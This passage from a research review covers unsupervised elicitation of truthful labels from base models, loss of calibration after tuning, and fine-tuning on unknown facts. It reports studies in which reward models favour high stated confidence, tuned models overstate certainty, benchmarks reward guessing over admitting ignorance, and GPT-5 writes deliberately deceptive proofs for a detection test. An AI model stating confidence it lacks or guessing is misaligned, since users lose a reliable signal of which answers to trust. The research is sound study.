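After the search, the same base model judges new claims, either with the labelled claims as examples in a long prompt or after being fine-tuned on them.

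### Results with Llama 3

Wen and colleagues tested base versions of Llama 3.1 on three tasks. In TruthfulQA, the models judged whether a proposed answer was correct. In GSM8K verification, they judged whether a proposed solution was correct. In Alpaca, a dataset of paired answers, they judged which answer in each pair was more helpful and harmless. The table gives the accuracy after fine-tuning on different sets of labels.

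| Source of the training labels | TruthfulQA (70B) | GSM8K verification (8B) | Alpaca (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be correct | 92.0% | 78.1% | none exist |
| One human annotator per pair | not tested | not tested | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |

With no examples, the base models scored about 60%, 48% and 50% on the three tasks. On the two tasks that have known-correct labels, ICM came within about a point of the accuracy reached with those labels. On Alpaca, the test answers were the majority votes of four people, and ICM predicted those votes slightly better than training on single annotators' choices did.

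On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than known-correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama but matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model did better here, unlike in 2021, although judging a proposed answer is easier than writing a true one.

Accuracy only partly explains why ICM's labels worked. When Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until their accuracy matched ICM's, the base model learned less from them than from ICM's labels.

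### The comparison with chat models

ICM also beat commercial chat models by a large margin on all three tasks. The chat models received each question with no examples, whereas the base model had as many labelled claims as would fit in its prompt (160 for Alpaca) or was fine-tuned on them. The gap therefore doesn't show that tuning damaged the chat models' ability to tell true from false. GPT-4o also saw no examples when it produced the labels in the table.

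Examples can improve accuracy substantially even when their labels carry no information. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, gave base Llama models four examples with random labels. Accuracy rose by about 10 points on GSM8K verification and 13 on TruthfulQA. The gap between ICM and the chat models therefore combines the effects of tuning and examples. Running ICM on the base and chat versions of the same model would separate them.

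Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, came closer to a fair comparison by giving chat models many human-labelled examples. They tested four open models on a collection of everyday moral judgements. Without examples, the chat models beat their base versions, by about 8 points for Llama. The examples helped the chat models only marginally, and ICM on the base versions still did better, with at least 81% accuracy for every model. A lack of examples is therefore unlikely to explain all of ICM's advantage on this task. But the "correct" answers were the opinions of crowd workers, so a model could score well by predicting what people would say.

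### Blog authors and poems about the sun

To test whether ICM could do better than human labelers, Wen and colleagues showed the model two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. Five annotators got about 60% right. ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as a model trained on the correct answers.

A base model can plausibly learn to tell whether a man or a woman wrote a text without reading any explanation of how. Men and women wrote its pretraining data, and guessing who is writing helps to predict the next word. The result shows that a base model's knowledge isn't limited to what its readers could judge. ICM may deserve less of the credit, though, because Shrivastava and colleagues used a slightly different prompt and got about 75% accuracy from the base model with no examples and about 78% with correctly labeled ones.

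Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They had Claude write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and they labeled that poem the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. Mentioning the sun isn't part of the model's concept of a good poem, so consistency among labels could not reveal the researchers' preference, though a few correct labels might have.

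### Attempts to repeat the results

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM code with settings that the original team confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 pairs. On the blog posts, it reached 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have given much better results, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

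They then tried simpler methods. In the best one, the model labels some claims, uses those labels as examples for labelling more, and removes contradictions after each round. This closed 83% to 100% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and a prompt full of correct ones. It was also much faster, labelling 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whereas ICM took hours to label 256. Mutual predictability may therefore matter less than Wen and colleagues thought, although reusing earlier labels as examples also favours labels that predict one another. A commenter who had mentored follow-up work expressed the same doubt in reply to a forum announcement of ICM, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Another commenter, who was replicating ICM, gave more credit to the consistency rules and to words like "truthfulness" in the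 prompts.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the original prompts, which ended with a space. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so a base model tends to produce a number after a separate space. Given "The capital of France is ", for example, the model continued with a distance from Spain instead of "Paris". Removing the space slightly improved the scores with no examples, and improved the scores with randomly labelled examples by more. The baseline was therefore a little too low.

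The other flaw affects TruthfulQA, the only one of the three tasks about common misconceptions. The consistency rule grouped the proposed answers to each question by their true labels. For example, one question is about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg share a label. If the model confidently labels London false, the rule makes it label the others false too. The grouping therefore reveals part of the answer key. This probably explains only some of the 90.9%, because Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse.

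Correct labels also have an advantage when there are many of them. When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 points, while the simple methods gained little or nothing and some collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size. Their explanation is that large training runs teach the model something new, whereas labels the model produced itself can only bring out what it already had.

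### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

Why should labels that fit together be true? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Each answer here depends only on the earlier ones. ICM conditions each label on all the others, so they treat it as a close variant.

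In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations, with mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries. Mustard is then more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, at 30% against 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. Similarly, a myth may be more common than the fact on every question, but the facts together could still be the most likely set of answers if writers who get one right tend to get the others right too.

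Coherence with its sign reversed is the number of bits needed to write down the answers for someone who has the model. Statisticians often penalise long descriptions to stop a learner from fitting a few labelled examples with an overcomplicated rule, which is called regularisation. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a learner that balances accuracy on N labelled examples against description length. With probability 1 − δ:

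accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 2 × (bits needed for the correct answers) + log₂ e

With 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is at least 80% if the model can encode the correct answers in 100 bits, but only 37% if it needs 1,000. The guarantee is strongest for the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that produces correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available. That is plausible for school mathematics but less so for TruthfulQA, because pretraining fits the model to what people write, and TruthfulQA consists of questions on which what people write differs from the truth.

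The theorem gives the best lower bound in the worst case, so another penalty might still do better on ordinary problems, and the paper doesn't compare any. The guarantee also assumes labelled examples, which ICM doesn't use. The paper conjectures that coherence works alone because the pretrained model already carries the information in its training data, and that this information takes the place of labels. It supports this with a heuristic argument rather than a proof.

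In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues compared base, chat and reasoning versions of Qwen3. They used each version to compute the coherence of eight chatbots' answers, then measured how well it tracked the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. As the models got larger, the match improved most for the base versions and least for the chat versions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes coherence track accuracy less closely. But LMArena ratings reflect people's preferences, which are a poor measure of truth, and eight chatbots is a small sample.

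In a second, more relevant experiment, researchers asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and for wrong but convincing ones. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each solution on its own. But across about five related problems, the honest solutions helped to predict one another more than the deceptive ones did. This is encouraging, though GPT-5 was told to deceive, and natural mistakes may not show the same pattern.

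### When the most coherent labels aren't the true ones

A conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that most such theories contradict so much of the pretraining data that the model would find them improbable, though they admit that this may not always single out the truth. Their reply works well for beliefs that few people hold, but less well for a mistake that most writers share, because it contradicts much less of the data.

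In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something other than truth stands out. They used base versions of Llama 3.1 to test several methods that read the network's internal activity and one that feeds the model's own labels back as examples. The labeling method takes less compute than ICM, which they did not run.

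- In GSM8K verification, they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually cost less than 5 points, and a change of tense less than 2.
- They asked whether statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were true. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.
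- They asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. Most methods labelled them at least as much by toxicity, but the stand-in for ICM did not.
- They mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) deliberately applied ICM to opinions, using it to infer how people from particular countries would answer survey questions. On one set of global opinions, ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the real answers. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did worse, as in Wen and colleagues' test. The gains were large for Turkey and Jordan, absent for Nigeria and Russia, and negative for Brazil. ICM can thus recover either facts or a country's opinions, depending on which the prompt and the claims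 emphasize.

Canavan and colleagues also point out that developers would use these methods mainly where people can't check the answers, so nobody would notice if the labels followed politics instead of the facts.

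## Does tuning weaken a model's sense of how likely it is to be right?

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as their probabilities imply, so that about 140 of 200 answers with a probability of 0.7 are right. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested gave about the same confidence for political opinions as for mathematics, which doesn't help people decide which answers to trust. A tuned model could recall as many facts as its base model, yet its probabilities could be a worse guide to which answers are guesses.

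Pretraining rewards calibration directly. Suppose "1939" comes next in 70% of the documents that contain a certain phrase. If the model gives "1939" probability p and the only alternative probability 1 − p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. Raising p to 0.95 increases the average loss from 0.61 to 0.93.

### Calibration error

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and it then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

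ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

The table shows invented results for a base model and its tuned version on the same 100 questions.

| Confidence | Base: answers | Base: average confidence | Base: right | Tuned: answers | Tuned: average confidence | Tuned: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 0.50 | 9 | 10 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 60–80% | 30 | 0.70 | 21 | 10 | 0.70 | 6 |
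| 80–100% | 50 | 0.90 | 44 | 80 | 0.95 | 64 |

The base model's gaps are 0.05, 0 and 0.02, so its error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02. The tuned model's gaps are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15, and its error is 0.14. Both models get 74 questions right, so an accuracy score would show no difference between them.

A model can have an ECE of 0 even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, it could give all 100 answers a confidence of 0.74 when 74 of them are right. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. If every answer has its bin's average confidence, the base model scores 0.166, the model that always gives 0.74 scores 0.192, and the tuned model scores 0.196.

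Studies also choose their bins differently, and some count only the model's preferred answer while others count every option, so error figures can be compared within a study but not between studies.

### Multiple-choice tests before and after tuning

OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on part of MMLU and that post-training significantly reduced its calibration. It published calibration curves for both versions but did not quantify the error. Since post-training barely changed the model's average exam score, GPT-4 seems to have lost calibration without losing accuracy overall.

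Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tried to find which stage of training weakens calibration. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on equal amounts of two kinds of data: Alpaca, which a language model had generated from 175 seed tasks, and conversations that volunteers had written for the OpenAssistant project. They then measured calibration on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU. Fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration more, and the harm generally grew with each pass through the data. One pass through the volunteers' conversations improved calibration on MMLU, but later passes reversed the gain. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its examples are so similar.

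They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model and found no significant further rise in the error. This was a mild test, because they trained only an adapter at this stage, and adapters had limited the rise in error in their instruction-tuning experiments. The result fits the idea that supervised fine-tuning causes most of the harm, but heavier reinforcement learning might still add to it.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separate the effect of the weights from that of the chat template. They tested six pairs of models on MMLU and read the probabilities of the four answer letters.

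| Model | Error, base | Error, tuned, no template | Error, tuned, with template | Accuracy, base to tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% to 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% to 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% to 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% to 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% to 58.1% |
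| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% to 74.5% |

On average, the change in weights raised the error by 0.131 and the template added another 0.027, so an unfamiliar prompt format explains little of the increase. Tuning slightly improved Gemma 3 27B's MMLU score but more than doubled its calibration error. The same model gave far fewer correct areas after tuning in Khalil and Mourad's test.

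### When tuning improves calibration

Tuning doesn't always make calibration worse. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) also started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and tested on MMLU. They measured the average squared distance between a model's calibration curve and a perfect one.

| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, base | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
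| LLaMA, instruction-tuned | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

The SuperHF paper reports that RLHF slightly improved calibration when applied to the base model and worsened it when applied to the instruction-tuned one. The paper's own method, SuperHF, improved it for both models. SuperHF has the model write several answers, then trains it on the one a reward model scores highest, using the ordinary supervised loss plus a penalty for diverging from the original model.

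The result in the first column is just as surprising. Instruction tuning cut the error by more than half, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that it generally raised the error of the same base model. The training data may explain the difference, since Mukobi and colleagues used about 12,000 examples written by employees of the company Databricks, and Zhu and colleagues had also found that human-written data did less harm. The two groups also measured error differently.

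*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested more pairs on identifying what users of a voice assistant wanted, and computed confidence from the probability of the generated text. Of eight tuned models, five were worse calibrated than their base versions and three were better. Tuning roughly halved the calibration error of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The smaller one's base version had an error of 0.220, about twice that of the worst base model in the MMLU table. Perhaps tuning mostly helps models that start out badly calibrated, though the test used only 500 requests from one dataset.

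### Forecasts of growth that stops

Multiple-choice tests measure only one kind of confidence. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger asked models to forecast a range of outcomes instead. They gave base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, the rising part of 100 simulated epidemics as plain numbers, and asked for later values as five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. In each simulation, a public-health measure eventually stopped the growth.

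The score compares the forecast probability with the result at every threshold, so a forecast far above the true value is penalized heavily. At the longest range, 210 steps ahead, post-training made the forecasts significantly worse. Errors grew at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. On 100 series that grew in a straight line, tuning had no significant effect for either model. In a wider comparison of models, Merrill and colleagues traced similar errors to the 90th percentile of the forecasts, which followed the growth upwards and was far too high when the growth stopped.

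A tuned model can do well on average and still give too little probability to a change of direction. This is a different failure from giving one answer letter too much probability. Merrill and colleagues caution that their comparison combines RLHF with the rest of post-training, so it can't show which stage caused the problem.

### Base models judging their own answers

Outside exams, confidence is useful only if it applies to answers the model produced itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models were well calibrated when a question listed its options by letter, and larger models generally did better. The options had to be visible because the probability of a correct answer otherwise splits between "Washington", "George Washington" and every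 other way of writing it. Replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration.

For open questions, the model first wrote an answer. It was then shown the question with this proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability it gave to (A), called P(True), is its confidence. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than the rest. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped further, mainly on questions with short answers.

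They also trained the models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a trivia question it could answer a higher chance of success than one it couldn't 86% of the time. When the task was to predict the last word of a story passage, the figure fell to 61%, where 50% is chance. Training on several tasks, including the story passages, raised the story figure to 85%. From trivia alone, the model had evidently learned something about its own limits, but much of it did not carry over to new kinds of question.

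### Sharpening and temperature

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test on models they had trained with RLHF. The models looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three benchmarks. If a model gives one option 95% and splits the remaining 5% equally among three others, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the first option to 63%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model gives the same answers with less confidence.

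If one setting can repair the confidence on several benchmarks, RLHF probably made the model overconfident in a fairly uniform way, without destroying the information about which answers were doubtful. The mathematics of RLHF suggests why. Mukobi and colleagues show that when training maximises reward with a penalty β for drifting from the starting model, as Ouyang and colleagues' did, the best possible result is:

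P(answer after RLHF) ∝ P(answer before) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a starting model gives one answer 60% and another 40%. If the reward model scores the first answer one point higher and β is 0.5, the first answer's odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, and its probability rises to 92%. The reward causes this increase whether or not the first answer is more likely to be true. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

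### Confidence in words

Chatbot users don't see these probabilities. They see text, which may give a percentage, a phrase such as "fairly sure" or no indication of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared several ways of measuring confidence on the same six pairs. The table averages their results. For its last three rows, they asked the model about each of the four options separately.

| Measure of confidence | Error, base | Error, tuned, with template |
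|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Tuning made all four measures worse, but the base models were already poor at stating their confidence in words, with errors about six times as large as for the answer letters. Only one option in four is right, so a model that always gave 25% as its confidence would have an error of 0, and one that always gave 86% would have an error of 0.61, the same as the tuned models.

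A base model's good calibration on multiple choice is therefore of limited use to ordinary users. It depends on lettered options, which real questions rarely have, and on software that reads the probabilities. P(True) needs a second prompt and works best with solved examples. If a user asks a base model how sure it is, it will most likely reply with whatever a person would write at that point in a document, which may have little to do with the model's chance of being right.

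RLHF can also directly change the confidence a model states. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. Fine-tuned models gave a wide spread of ratings, while their RLHF versions gave mostly high ones. To find out why, the team gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random high confidence rating and one with a random low rating. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the high rating higher, even for answers that people had rejected. Zhu and colleagues' finding that RLHF does little further harm to calibration may therefore hold for a model's probabilities but not for its stated confidence.

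A tuned model may still contain a signal of how likely it is to be right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions related to confidence from the internal states of base models and added them to the states of their tuned versions. This changed the tuned models' stated confidence in all three model families tested. The paper suggests that the tuned models kept the signal but fail to express it faithfully. That is plausible, but a direction that can change stated confidence doesn't necessarily track how likely the answer is to be right.

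### Reward for guessing

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who also worked on the six-pair comparison, argue that post-training degrades calibration because developers optimise what they measure and rarely measure calibration. Their September 2026 position paper, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, has no new experiments, but they checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None included calibration results, although OpenAI had published them for GPT-4.

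They also take up an argument from a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks reward guessing. A benchmark typically gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then expects 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from admitting its ignorance. If a wrong answer cost c points, guessing would pay only when

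p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

Kalai and colleagues proposed penalties for wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want benchmarks to report calibration next to accuracy, which is compatible with such penalties.

The argument explains well why a model would answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. It explains overconfidence less directly, since a model could guess and still say that it is only 10% sure, and most benchmarks would neither reward nor penalize it for adding that. The preference that Leng and colleagues found in reward models is a more direct cause of high stated confidence.

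### Restoring calibration

The repairs that take the least compute leave the model's weights unchanged. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single temperature with one that a small predictor chooses for each token. On three benchmarks, this improved the calibration of models trained with RLHF by 10–50% compared with earlier repair methods. Other methods use the base model as the standard. *BaseCal* (2026) describes earlier work by Luo and colleagues that picks the temperature at which a tuned model's probabilities best match its base model's. BaseCal itself recovers calibration from the tuned model's internal states. Neither of these two methods needs correct answers, but both can only be as good as the base model's calibration and need access to its weights.

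Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues improved tuned models' calibration by changing where an answer appears in the chat. They showed the models a question with an answer, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer appeared in their own turn, by an average of 0.16 for P(True) and 0.27 for confidence levels in words. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the calibration error on MMLU by an average of 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.26 for confidence levels in words. The reductions were between 0.08 and 0.11 for GPT-5.2, but only 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages.

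Leng and colleagues changed the training instead. In one method, they retrained the reward model to give higher scores to high stated confidence on answers people had chosen and to low stated confidence on answers people had rejected. Compared with ordinary RLHF on Llama 3 8B, this lowered the calibration error on GSM8K by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

Their other method leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts the reward:

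adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence rating, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer earns 1 point when the recent average is 2. The adjusted reward is 0.2 if the model said it was 90% sure and 1.8 if it said 10%. The model learns to state low confidence in answers that earn less than average. But the scores come from the reward model, so a fluent false answer that scores above average earns more when the model states high confidence in it.

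## Does training on facts the base model lacks teach it to make things up?

Leng and colleagues traced high stated confidence to the reward model, but supervised fine-tuning may encourage false answers at an earlier stage. Suppose a labeler writes a training answer about a minor composer and mentions that he died in Graz. If the base model gives "Graz" a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is 4.6, and training pushes the probability up. The model can lower the loss by storing this fact about this composer, or by becoming more likely to name an Austrian city whenever a sentence about a composer reaches "died in". The labeler knew the fact but the base model lacked it, so the example reinforces a guess that happens to be right.

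John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and several other researchers conjectured that a model trained on many answers containing facts it lacks learns to produce plausible facts whether or not it knows them. The model might then answer questions it should decline. It might also get questions wrong that it used to get right, and most of the experiments measure this second effect.

### Sorting questions by what the base model knows

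Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They used short questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset drawn from the public database Wikidata. They asked the model each question with ten different few-shot prompts, each containing four solved questions of the same kind. For each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, which gave 170 answers per question.

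| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most probable answer is right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The most probable answer is right with some of the prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The most probable answer is never right, but at least one sample is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
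| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The Unknown label seems reliable. Whatever the researchers trained the model on, it later answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share of Unknown questions but keeping the mix of topics the same. Training ran for 50 passes through the data, by which point the model answered every training question correctly. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

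### Slow learning, then more errors

The model learned the Unknown answers far more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known answers and a small fraction of the Unknown ones. The Unknown questions had done almost no harm by then, since leaving them out of training gave nearly the same accuracy. With further training, the model learned the remaining Unknown answers and its test accuracy fell. Models trained only on the known questions lost very little accuracy from the same long training.

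Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results from every pass of every run:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known answers the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for Unknown answers. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For a training set that is half Unknown, it gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known answers and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. The measured accuracy for such a set was somewhat higher but fell by the same 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

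Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training data. Learning new answers to "Where is X located?" caused more errors on questions such as "Who founded Y?", though accuracy on the absent kinds fell by at most 6 points, compared with 14 for the kinds in the training data. The worst result came from a model trained for all 50 passes on Unknown questions only. It got 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test questions right, although the base model's most probable answer to them had always been correct.

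These are large losses of accessible knowledge, but they don't show that the model had learned to make things up. The models produced by ordinary fine-tuning answered every question, so the scores could not measure a greater tendency to guess. Gekhman and colleagues count any wrong answer to a question the base model could answer as a hallucination, but they accept that the fact may still be in the weights.

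### What the experiment implies about superficial alignment

Gekhman and colleagues took the slow learning as support for the view that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining. But they also found that fine-tuning taught more than a format. All their training sets had the same format, yet a model trained only on MaybeKnown questions reached 43.6% test accuracy, compared with 40.5% for one trained only on HighlyKnown questions. The difference came mainly from the MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% compared with 60.1%. Training on questions the model answered unreliably made it more reliable on other such questions, so the choice of examples affects how much of its knowledge a tuned model can state.

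The slow learning is weaker support for the hypothesis than it may seem. The model eventually learned every Unknown answer, and it could already produce the known answers it learned faster. The experiment also used a single model and one-line questions with one right answer. Real instruction-tuning data contains essays, code and conversation, and a single answer may mix a dozen facts the model knows with two it doesn't. Gekhman and colleagues left long answers for future work.

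### Interference between similar names

To look for the cause of the errors, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on small open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown training questions. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 93% accuracy on held-out facts it had known before training, then lost about 15 points as it learned the answers to the Unknown questions. When the researchers left those questions out, its accuracy stayed stable.

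They considered three explanations. The model might be learning to answer regardless of what it knows, as Schulman argues. It might be running out of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old facts about similar things.

To tell these explanations apart, they invented places and paired each with a real country. Some places had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had arbitrary codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the invented facts with both kinds of name. After a million new facts, accuracy on the held-out real places had fallen by 39 points with the city-like names and by no more than 4 points with the codes. A habit of answering should have done equal harm with either kind of name, and a shortage of room should have done more harm as the number of facts grew, whichever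 kind was used.

Names between the two extremes did intermediate damage. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the cosine between the model's internal states, before fine-tuning, for the invented names and for real cities, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
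| City-like, with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that looks up an answer from the internal state for the subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for every subject in proportion to how far its internal state overlaps with Bergadena's. Milan overlaps a good deal, so "Greece" gains on "Italy" as the answer for Milan. After M new facts, the accumulated overlap with an old fact is

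S = M × average squared overlap

and the chance of losing the old fact rises with S and falls with its margin, the lead that its answer had over the next-best one. Facts that the base model held by a narrow margin should therefore go first. That would fit Khalil and Mourad's results, in which the gap was largest for precise numbers and smallest for borders.

The formula is only a rough guide. If the similarities in the table are the relevant overlaps, S is about 5,000 for 10,000 city-like names and about 200,000 for a million codes, yet the codes did less damage. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the account predicts the order of the conditions, which it does when the number of facts is held fixed.

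The contrast between names and codes is good evidence that interference, rather than a habit of guessing, makes a model lose facts it used to state. But it doesn't rule out that training also encourages guessing. The held-out questions covered only facts the model could state before training, so a model trained on a million codes might have become much more likely to guess about unfamiliar places without scoring lower on this test.

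### Freezing layers and self-distillation

A language model's attention layers carry information between tokens. Its feed-forward layers process each token separately, and earlier research had linked them to storing facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried training one kind of layer while freezing the other.

| Weights that training could change | New facts learned | Held-out facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
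| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | none to learn | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned the question format, so this method is a sensible choice for a developer who wants to change how a model answers without changing its factual knowledge.

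Their other remedy, self-distillation, allows the model to learn new facts. They first fine-tune the model for one pass on known questions, so that it picks up the format, and save a frozen copy as the teacher. They then train on all the questions with an added penalty:

loss = −log p(answer) + Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_model)

The sum runs over the vocabulary at each position and grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the teacher's. The full version also rescales the probabilities with a temperature. With this penalty, the model lost about 2 points on the held-out facts instead of 15, and it learned the new facts nearly as well as before. Penalties on changes to the weights helped much less, leaving held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. This is presumably because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in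 the answers.

Kaplan and colleagues then fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples from Alpaca. They wrote questions about the facts in these examples, sorted them by what the base model knew, and kept some for testing. A larger model judged how often the tuned model's general answers were better than a reference.

| Training | Answers preferred | Held-out facts recalled |
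|---|---|---|
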